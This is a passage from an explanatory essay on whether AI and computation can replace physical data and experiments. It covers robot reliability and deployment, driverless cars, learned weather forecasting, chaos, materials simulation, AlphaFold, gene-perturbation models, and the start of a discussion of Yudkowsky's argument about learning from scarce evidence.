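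Real trials can add new information. If a robot tries 100 generated ways of opening the packaging and the developers keep only those that work, the selected data also depends on the results $T$, and the limit rises to $I(W; D, A, T)$. A "success" or "failure" result adds at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits when one attempt in a hundred succeeds. A full recording of the trial, including force and touch, can add far more. World models can therefore greatly reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs for actions that people have already filmed, but developers still need real trials for contact and materials that nobody has recorded.

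## Reliability, hardware and deployment

A robot that succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts is good enough for a demonstration video but may be useless to an employer. Someone has to stand by to clear up and restart it after each failure, and that person could often have done the job instead.

How reliable a robot must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, an essay in the newsletter It Can Think, puts the success rate needed for most useful work at 97 to 99.9% or higher. Deepu Talla, who leads robotics at NVIDIA, measures reliability in "nines", where two nines means 99% and three means 99.9%. According to EE World, he wants two or three nines from a warehouse vehicle, six to eight from a self-driving car and 15 from a surgical robot. Fifteen nines means one failure in a million billion, a rate that no surgeon achieves and nobody could measure,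 so the figure is best read as meaning that a surgical robot should almost never fail.

### How errors compound

Most jobs have several steps, and all of them have to work. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a job of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P = p^n$$

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
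| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time still fails nearly one in five 20-step jobs. According to Understanding AI, the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take people several minutes at most. Longer jobs leave more room for errors.

The formula assumes that one failed step ruins the whole job. If the robot instead notices each failure and gets one more try with the same odds, a step that works 99% of the time fails only once in 10,000 times. The 20-step job then succeeds 99.8% of the time, more often than if each step worked 99.9% of the time with no second tries. Generalist describes this kind of recovery in GEN-1's work with car parts. When a washer slips, the robot may put it down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slot to adjust its grip, or use its other hand. But a robot cannot retry a step if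 it has dropped the wine glass, or if it doesn't notice that anything went wrong.

### How much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose a robot has completed $n$ attempts without a failure. If its true failure rate is $f$, the chance of such a run is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

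Generalist published videos of GEN-1 packing phones over 100 times in a row without intervention, folding boxes over 200 times and packing blocks over 1,800 times. The table applies the rule to these runs and gives the chance of completing each one without intervention if the robot needed help in 1% of attempts.

| Job | Unbroken run | Upper bound on the rate of interventions | Chance of the run at a 1% rate |
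|---|---|---|---|
| Packing phones | 100 | 3% | 37% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | about 1 in 70 million |

The two shorter runs are consistent with the 99% success rates that Generalist reports for those jobs, but they are too short to establish a higher rate. The run of 1,800 is much stronger evidence of reliability, but only for packing blocks.

A robot can also make mistakes during a run without human intervention. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), describes a Dyna Robotics robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with nobody intervening. Its success rate was 99.4%, so it failed on about five napkins.

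The rule also holds only if the run is the whole test. A robot that folds 10,000 boxes with a 99% success rate will almost certainly fold 300 in a row without a failure at some point, and a company that published only that stretch would make the robot look more reliable than it is.

Testing can be a physical bottleneck even when training is not, because high reliability takes a long time to demonstrate. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability takes 3,000 attempts without a failure, or ten hours at 12 seconds each. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes 3 million, which at the same pace is more than a year of nonstop work for one robot. Someone usually has to put the objects back after each attempt, a chore that *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* contrasts with tests of language models. If the developers then change the policy, the old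 trials no longer prove much about the new one.

### Where robots already work

Rivière and Denain examined 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They judged each task by whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape, and looked for evidence of reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which means coping with new objects, places and tasks. They left out machines that follow a script or a remote operator, which excludes most industrial robots. They then sorted the tasks into five stages:

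| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Taking a person through a large building, delivering food |
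| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses, navigating underwater |

Robots did best where small errors are harmless or where people can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. Being 10 cm off course is acceptable when a robot crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles items as different as books and bags of Skittles at close to human speed, but it works in an area closed to people and requests human help when it gets stuck. Although no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen, roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems like Vulcan succeed over 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

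Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck because it largely determines whether a learned policy is worth using. A factory that repeats one task can buy a conventional machine, which will outperform a robot trained on that task alone. A learned policy is useful when objects and surroundings change, but few demonstrations had tested it under those conditions. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a lockbox and a door, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. Laundry and tidying were exceptions, because the company's robots also did these tasks in unfamiliar homes.

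The review's evidence is uneven. Much of it comes from companies' own videos, and where nobody had published a failure rate, Rivière and Denain sometimes inferred high reliability from continued commercial use. The review appeared in February 2026, two months before π0.7 folded shirts on an unfamiliar robot. Their conclusion about transfer still seems right, however, because π0.7's success rate of 60 to 80% on unfamiliar tasks is well below the 97% that most useful work requires.

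### Hardware limits

A policy can produce only movements the robot's motors can make, and can respond only to what its sensors detect. More training data cannot change either limit, but it can show that the hardware is capable of more than people thought.

Hands are one hardware limit on robots. Goldberg told The Robot Report in September 2025 that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain described a Figure robot moving glasses, bowls and plates between a sink, a dishwasher and cabinets, though it did not handle forks or knives. Goldberg argues on The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010* that simpler grippers often work better than human-like ones, so complicated hands may not be the answer. Other hardware limits rule out some tasks entirely. A one-armed cleaning robot from Loki Robotics can carry a trash bag out of a building, but it cannot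 close the bag.

Touch sensing has mattered less than many experts expected, at least for doing a task once. The designer of a set of household challenges for robots told Scientific American that he had thought turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. But their success rate across his challenges averaged about 52%, and nobody has shown how many of the failures a sense of touch would prevent. Sensors do matter for precision, as Xu and colleagues found when they removed the wrist camera in their peg simulations.

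A robot's response time limits its speed. Policies usually choose an action five to fifty times a second, so a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 1 to 10 cm before the policy can correct it. Generalist adds that faster movement blurs the camera images and changes how friction behaves. Developers can slow the robot down, and Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. They consider this a minor obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Their argument holds at the faster end of the range, where 20 hours of robot work equals nearly seven hours of human work, but not at the slower end, where it equals only two. GEN-1 folds a box in 12 seconds, which suggests that better software can still recover much of the lost speed.

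Power hardly matters for an arm plugged into the wall, but it seriously limits mobile robots. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a full charge, so an eight-hour shift would take four charges. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground.

Wear is the hardest to judge, because companies publish few figures on it and most of their test runs last a day or less. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds for 20 hours a day would fold more than 2 million a year, and a one-day test shows little about how its fingers and joints would hold up over that many. Hardware faults disrupted even the Allen Institute's short trials with real doors. A policy can compensate for some damage, as Skild's does when a motor jams, but someone still has to replace the motor.

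Even a reliable robot has to work with the machines around it. Talla says many factories run on control systems that are 20 to 30 years old and vary so much that writing the connecting software by hand is essentially impossible. He expects AI agents to write it, though his company sells the computers and software for such projects.

### Learning on the job

Robots at work can supply the data that their developers lack. In a deployment loop, a robot does a paid job, a remote operator takes over when it gets stuck, and the company records both the robot's work and the operator's. The developers train the next policy on those recordings, and if the robot then needs less help, more customers can afford it.

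Physical Intelligence (2026) published some evidence that the loop works. Its partner Weave runs laundry-folding robots in the San Francisco area. Including Weave's recordings in pre-training cut interventions per load by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. At another partner, Ultra, robots packed customers' orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, people controlled a robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. These are the companies' own results, and they show robots improving at the job that produced the data, which is easier than learning a new one.

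The loop is hard to start because customers won't pay for a robot that can't yet do useful work. Deepak Pathak of Skild called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" when speaking to Understanding AI.

Deployed robots tend to produce repetitive data. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that the easiest way to make a robot reliable is to restrict its task, and that a restricted task teaches it little about anything else. Physical Intelligence's test of π0.7 with less varied data supports this concern about repetition. Failures, the most informative recordings, also become rare as a robot improves. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time needs 10,000 attempts to produce 100 failures, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time needs 100,000. Xiaomi took about four months to raise its success rate at inserting a type of nut from 90.2% to 98%.

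The essay makes an exception for homes, where new objects and arrangements appear every day. According to the essay, the problem should shrink as the number of robots grows, provided companies can share the data their robots record.

### Goldberg's proposal

In the 2025 editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the source of the 100,000-year estimate, Goldberg proposed a way to start the loop. Companies would build the first robots largely by conventional engineering, with separate modules for tasks such as path planning, and use learned models where those work better. Engineers can test and repair each module separately, which helps them reach the reliability customers demand. The robots would collect data as they worked, and companies would then expand into related skills.

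One of his examples is his own company, Ambi Robotics. Its machines have sorted more than 100 million packages, though they still drop one a few times an hour and people have to help. The company has since moved from sorting packages to stacking them. It gathered its 22 years of robot data in four years. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years, so the proposal depends on deploying far more robots as well as on getting the first ones into use.

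Roboticists object that conventional engineering works only for tasks engineers can describe. In the debate reported by MIT CSAIL, Daniela Rus said equations based on basic physics cannot capture jobs such as folding laundry or working safely beside a person on an assembly line. Russ Tedrake added that as his team collected more demonstrations, its robots began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers had previously programmed by hand. Leslie Kaelbling, arguing the other side, warned that systems built without models may work until they suddenly fail.

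Dyna's results have also weakened the case for starting with engineered robots. Its learned policy folded more than 200,000 towels for paying customers in three months, so companies can now start the loop with learned policies, at least for simple and uniform items. Goldberg expects such policies to prevail eventually, but defends engineering as the safest choice for the next few years. His proposal does not solve the problem of repetition, because most industrial robots, as he acknowledges, do work that hardly varies, and a robot will not learn to cook by sorting packages.

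### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars have been the longest test of the deployment loop. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and it took about 14 years to reach a million miles with no human driver, a total Waymo (2023) reported in February 2023. Waymo (2023) put the total at over 7 million miles that December, and Waymo reports 271.3 million through June 2026, so the distance has doubled roughly every six months. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the latest total is about 1,500 years of driving, far more than any collection of robot data. By November 2026 the cars were operating in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

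Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used public crash reports and published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison leaves out freeways and includes no cities with much snow, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the company's crash rate per mile has fallen every year since 2023.

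Even this distance is too short to establish whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If they had been in no fatal crashes, the 3/n rule would imply only that their rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the overall death rate on American roads. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

Driving suits the loop unusually well because it is a single task, it is valuable enough to justify years of investment, and ordinary traffic keeps producing new situations. Remote staff can also advise the cars, so the cars don't have to handle every situation on their own. But recordings from millions of miles of driving were not enough for Tesla, which still put people in its first robotaxis in Austin to intervene. Household robots can start work at a lower level of reliability, because most of their mistakes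 do less harm than a crash, but they have many more kinds of task to learn.

Simulation helped Waymo test its software on events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Driving is also easier to simulate than handling objects, because a car mostly has to avoid contact. Waymo still uses its crash record on real roads to check whether its safety testing was right, and that record grows only as fast as its cars accumulate miles.

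## When computation can replace an experiment

Waymo can rerun a fatal crash on a computer because engineers know how cars move. Scientists would like to simulate materials, molecules and living cells in the same way. Anima Anandkumar, who builds AI models of physical systems, argues that the time and cost of experiments hold science back more than a lack of ideas does. She thinks AI will help science most by making many experiments unnecessary.

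Whether computation can replace an experiment depends partly on how well scientists understand the system. In *Decoding complexity through machine learning is redefining scientific discovery*, Vinuesa, Cinnella and colleagues (2026) group problems by whether researchers know all, some or hardly any of the governing equations, and add that a model needs more data when there is less theory. Some known equations take too much computation to solve, so it is more useful here to group problems by whether the equations can be solved as well as whether they are known. Computers can solve the equations of the weather well enough to make forecasts. Physicists know the equation for the electrons in a material, but cannot solve it exactly for anything of practical interest. Nobody has equations for how a cell responds to losing a gene.

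### Learned weather models

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for air, heat and moisture in steps of a few minutes. A learned model skips the equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write its basic step as

$$x(t+\Delta t) = \mathcal{N}_\theta\big(x(t)\big)$$

where $x(t)$ is the state of the global atmosphere, $\mathcal{N}_\theta$ is a neural network with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\Delta t$ is usually 6 to 24 hours. For a longer forecast, the program feeds each prediction back in, as robot developers do with world models.

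Developers train these networks on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. A physics model produces the reconstruction, and measurements from the time keep it close to what really happened. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained its AI system on 38 years of reanalysis and eight years of analyses from its operational forecasting system, according to its article *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

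The learned models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. In July 2025, ECMWF began running an AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts, alongside its conventional one and reported gains of up to 20% (ECMWF, 2025). WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that the American weather agency's AI ensemble stays useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than its conventional one. At sea, *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) found a gain of about one day for nearly all the variables it tested. However, for near-surface wind, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) cites scorecards in which ECMWF's AI ensemble did better in the tropics and the north but worse in the far south.

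Some of the AI models' advantage comes from how forecasters score accuracy. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is counted wrong both there and where the storm really was. A blurred forecast avoids both errors. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten-day forecasts from 11 weather centres for 122 dates in 2024. The AI forecasts were highly accurate, but by the tenth day the winds in all of them varied too little at scales below about 2,000 km. The AI models also produce only some of the quantities that forecasters need. Several centres therefore run hybrids, in which a physics model follows the AI forecast for large-scale patterns and fills in the detail.

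Researchers disagreed this year about whether learned models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking events. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes that result largely to the scoring method. Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell ignores false alarms, so it favors models that predict records often. The AI models rarely predicted records because they gave a single forecast close to the average of the likely outcomes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which give probabilities. The AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat over land in every region and at every forecast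 range tested. *Beyond the record* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for most other variables. The objection that AI cannot forecast events more extreme than its training data now looks weak for heat, though Hassanzadeh and colleagues still count unprecedented events such as extreme tropical cyclones among the models' failures.

Forty years of data was far less than some experts had expected to need. One earlier estimate was $10^{30}$ years, which assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that neural networks learn a general rule for how one state leads to the next, and can apply what happened in one region to another. The error in the $10^{30}$ estimate is a reason to be cautious about Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years of robot data, which also assumes a particular way of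 learning.

Learned weather models have replaced a large calculation, but they still depend on measurement. Satellites, balloons and weather stations supplied the records the models learned from, and must supply the starting point for each day's forecast. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system ECMWF is developing to forecast directly from observations. The system would remove the physics model but rely even more on the instruments.

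### The limit set by chaos

A forecast starts from measurements that are slightly wrong, and in a chaotic system the error grows roughly exponentially. If the initial error is $e_0$ and it grows at a rate $k$, then after a time $t$ it is $e_0\,e^{kt}$. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest value the user can tolerate, $e_{\max}$. Solving for that time gives

$$T = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{e_{\max}}{e_0}$$

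Because of the logarithm, each thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds the same amount of time, $\ln(1000)/k$, or about $6.9/k$. If errors double every two days, that is about 20 days.

The atmosphere is harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If successive improvements added four days, then two, then one, and so on, the total could never exceed eight days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used this kind of reasoning to argue that detailed forecasts have a limit, which most researchers put at about two weeks.

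Learned models do not reproduce this rapid growth of tiny errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leaves out small, fast processes. The omission seems to help the forecasts, because the model learns the average effect of those processes without letting their errors spread. The group compared two versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather. The version with one-hour steps behaved more like a physics model than the one with 24-hour steps, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. It also took 24 times as many steps, each of which could add error, so the comparison alone does not isolate the cause. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments with a much simpler chaotic system, where they could control exactly what the training data contained.

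*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) is one of a few results that appear to break the two-week limit. It reports skilful predictions of past weather up to at least 33 days ahead, but its method could not be used for a real forecast because it adjusted the starting conditions until the AI model GraphCast matched the weather that followed. The adjustments may also have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that such adjustments cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average, while the same starting conditions cut Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%. The smaller gain suggests that better measurements would help somewhat, but it doesn't show that anyone could forecast a month ahead.

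Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses a simpler system to argue that chaos limits any intelligence, however great. A ball bounces without friction between three round posts, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and standing $L$ = 5 cm apart. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, it meets the curved post at a slightly different angle, and the difference widens as it travels to the next post. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least

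$$\frac{2L}{R} = 5$$

If the uncertainty in the ball's position is the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, it grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next post. Placing the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would make about three bounces predictable, and the millionfold improvement to atomic precision would add fewer than nine more.

The arithmetic is sound, but its importance for AI is disputed. The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that such arguments would apply equally to people, who still manage to plan in a world full of chaotic systems. A reply under a LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* adds that being in control usually means avoiding situations that call for brilliant prediction. Heninger himself similarly observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it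 up a predictable ramp. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict from one set of measurements. People can overcome that limit by measuring again, as weather services do every day, but each new measurement is a physical step that a faster computer cannot remove.

### The cost of calculating electrons

The behavior of electrons determines most properties of a material, including its color, strength and how well it conducts electricity. The Schrödinger equation describes this behavior, but *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) states that physicists can solve it exactly only for hydrogen, which has a single electron.

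The difficulty is that every electron affects every other, so a calculation has to cover all their possible arrangements together. If a program divides each direction in space into $K$ points, then describing $N$ electrons takes about

$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only ten points in each direction, the description needs $10^{84}$ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

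Physicists therefore use approximations. The most common, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the full description with the density of electrons at each point in space. That takes only $K^3$ numbers, however many electrons there are. In exchange, the program has to estimate part of the effect that electrons have on one another, and no one knows the exact formula for it. A more accurate method, called GW, treats these effects in more detail. The time for a standard DFT calculation grows roughly as $N^3$, and for GW as $N^4$. If 100 electrons take one minute with DFT and 100 minutes with GW, larger systems would take:

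| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the slower method is not exact. Engineers who design solar cells and LEDs need to know a material's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The simplest form of DFT often gives a gap of half the true value or less. In tests published by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev in 2006, a careful version of GW was much more accurate, but was still off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Smidt notes that DFT's errors are largely systematic, so researchers know which results to distrust. An approximate method can also be good enough to discard the worst 90% of candidates before any laboratory work.

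Learned surrogate models make these calculations much faster. A surrogate is a fast approximation of a slow calculation, and in this field it usually predicts the energy of a group of atoms by adding up a contribution from each one:

$$E \approx \sum_i \varepsilon(\text{neighbors of atom } i)$$

A neural network learns the function $\varepsilon$ from thousands or millions of DFT results. Each contribution depends only on nearby atoms, so a calculation with ten times as many atoms takes about ten times as long, while DFT would take a thousand times as long. Smidt reports that surrogates come close to DFT's accuracy and can simulate systems that are thousands of times larger, or simulate them for thousands of times longer.

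The data for a surrogate comes from a computer, so developers can buy more of it without a laboratory. Open Molecules 2025, a dataset from Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, contains more than 100 million DFT calculations, which used about six billion hours of processor time. But a surrogate trained on DFT also learns DFT's mistakes:

$$|\text{surrogate} - \text{reality}| \le |\text{surrogate} - \text{DFT}| + |\text{DFT} - \text{reality}|$$

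More training data of the same kind reduces only the first term on the right. To reduce the second, researchers need a better theory, measurements, or calculations that use more computing power. Even a perfect method would not give the band gap of a particular piece of silicon unless someone had measured its impurities.

### From predicted materials to useful ones

The largest search for new materials shows how much work remains after the calculations. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system in which a neural network picked out promising crystals from a huge number of candidates. The developers checked these with DFT and added the results to the training data before the next round. The share of selected crystals that passed the DFT check rose from under 6% to over 80% without anyone having to make a crystal.

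The check was whether each crystal was stable, meaning that no combination of other known materials made of the same elements has a lower energy. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those already known, and about 381,000 of these remained stable when they were also compared with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. This supports the predictions but doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

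Far fewer have turned out to be useful. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) examined a sample of the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Stability is a weak test of all three. A chemist can't tell from it how to make the crystal or what it would be good for. The calculations also assume a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. In a real furnace, two similar metals may mix at random instead of taking separate places in the crystal, and the "new" compound may turn out to be a known one.

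Searches with a definite purpose have done better. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a search by Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries charged atoms through a battery. The team started with 32 million candidates. Learned models cut these to about 500,000 that were probably stable, and further calculations of the properties a battery needs left 18. The team then made several related compounds from the shortlist and confirmed that they conduct. Computation ruled out millions of candidates that nobody would ever have tested in a laboratory, but the few that remained still needed experiments, even where machines can now mix the powders. Making a material that conducts is also an early step towards a commercial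 battery.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

AI systems may be able to answer many scientific questions even when exact calculations would take too much computation. A proof that a problem is hard usually concerns exact answers to every possible case, but a scientist needs good answers to particular cases, and those may share patterns that a better method can use. Predicting protein structures is the most important example.

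A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Physicists know the forces involved, but simulating the folding of a typical protein atom by atom takes far too long. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that predicts the final shape without simulating the folding. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Google DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

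AlphaFold learned from experiments that biologists had been doing for half a century. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by the time of the contest. Its managers have estimated the average cost of a structure at about $100,000, which would put the cost of repeating the work at around $17 billion. Like the text on the internet, the structures were produced for other reasons and at no cost to AI developers, but each one took skilled laboratory work.

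Proteins had other advantages too. The task is almost always to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and for many proteins the sequence is enough. Biologists recorded the structures they found in a standard format, and journals required authors to deposit them. Evolution provided more data. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often survives only when the other changes to match, so comparing related proteins from many species reveals which parts are close together. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. The contest, held every two years since 1994, tested each method on unpublished structures, so developers could not overestimate their methods for long.

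For many purposes a prediction now replaces an experiment. A biologist who wants to know roughly what a protein looks like, or which part of it to alter, can look up the answer in seconds. Predictions are less reliable for fine detail. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. The predictions typically differed from the measured structures by 1.0 ångström, while two measurements of the same protein in different crystals differed by 0.6. An error of that size can matter to a chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket in the protein. Some predictions were wrong even where AlphaFold had reported very high confidence. Experimenters still deposit more than 10,000 structures a year, and many use a prediction as a first guess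 when they interpret their data.

RNA folds into shapes and obeys the same physics as proteins, but biologists have measured far fewer RNA structures and can infer fewer of them by comparing species. When the CASP structure-prediction contest added RNA in 2022, none of the top four teams relied on deep learning. Knowing the physics and having AlphaFold's network design were therefore not enough to produce an equivalent for RNA.

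Weather forecasting has most of the advantages that protein structure prediction had: decades of standardized public records, the same physics everywhere and a daily test against reality. Predicting crystal stability has some of them, since DFT can supply both the data and the test, but both are only as accurate as DFT itself. For most other properties of materials, such as how long a battery lasts or how a metal cracks, measurements are scattered, and laboratories make them in different ways. Smidt describes such data as patchy and inconsistent, which makes shared tests extremely difficult to build.

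### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which gives roughly 200 million pairs that could be switched together, and the results differ between cell types. No laboratory could test every pair in every cell type, so a model that predicted the results would be valuable.

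Several groups have built such models by training large networks on the gene activity of millions of cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. One test used an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The researchers compared them with a formula that simply adds the two separate effects:

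$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_0 + (y_A - y_0) + (y_B - y_0)$$

Here $y_0$ is the activity of each gene in an unaltered cell, on a logarithmic scale, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are its activity after biologists activate gene $A$ or gene $B$ alone. If activating $A$ raises some gene's activity by 2 units and activating $B$ raises it by 3, the formula predicts that activating both will raise it by 5.

Every deep-learning model had a larger error than this sum. The sum cannot predict the cases that interest biologists most, in which altering two genes together has an effect that would not be expected from altering either alone. But the models were no better at finding those cases than a baseline that predicted no change. For genes missing from the training data, no model consistently predicted the effect of an alteration better than a simple linear model or the average effect of the other genes.

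Part of the problem may be how the models are scored, as it was with extreme weather. Most genes hardly respond to most changes, so a model that always predicts the average response gets a low error while revealing nothing about any particular gene. Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, that the networks do better on measures that reward predicting distinctive responses correctly. This is evidence that the networks have learned something, but not that they are accurate enough to replace the experiment.

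The kind of data also matters. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that data from a large atlas of unaltered cells improved predictions only slightly, while data from gene-altering experiments in another type of cell helped more. Data from unaltered cells show which genes tend to be active together, but not which gene causes the other to change. Developers have begun to collect more data from altered cells. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained its 2025 model State on data from more than 100 million cells, drawn from 70 cell lines, that experimenters had altered or treated with drugs. State mainly predicts how a new type of cell will respond to a treatment already tested on other types, so experimenters still have to test each treatment on some cells first.

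## Learning more from existing data and from fewer experiments

Even where computation cannot replace experiments, scientists may be able to run fewer of them. They can draw more conclusions from existing results and choose each new experiment to rule out as many possibilities as it can. How much AI could add depends on how much more scientists could learn from their evidence than they do now.

### Yudkowsky's argument

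The best-known argument for large gains comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The flickering stops after a month and a half, leaving scientists with about four million bits that form a single picture. Another picture arrives every ten years. People use the first few to work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, where only moments have passed.

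Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that there is a limit. One bit of evidence removes, on average, at most half of the remaining probability, so picking out one of $N$ equally likely hypotheses takes at least $\log_2 N$ bits. But this minimum is small compared with the data available. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one of a million hypotheses, and an uncompressed frame from a basic webcam contains about seven million bits, though many of them are redundant.

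Yudkowsky's picture of an ideal reasoner is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and favors the shorter ones:

$$P(h \mid d) \propto 2^{-\ell(h)}\,P(d \mid h)$$

Here $\ell(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for hypothesis $h$, and $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability of seeing data $d$ if $h$ is true. The basic laws of physics can be written as short programs, so a fairly small amount of the right evidence could make them more probable than competing hypotheses. No real machine can do this calculation, because it would take infinite computing power.

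### Too many theories and too much noise

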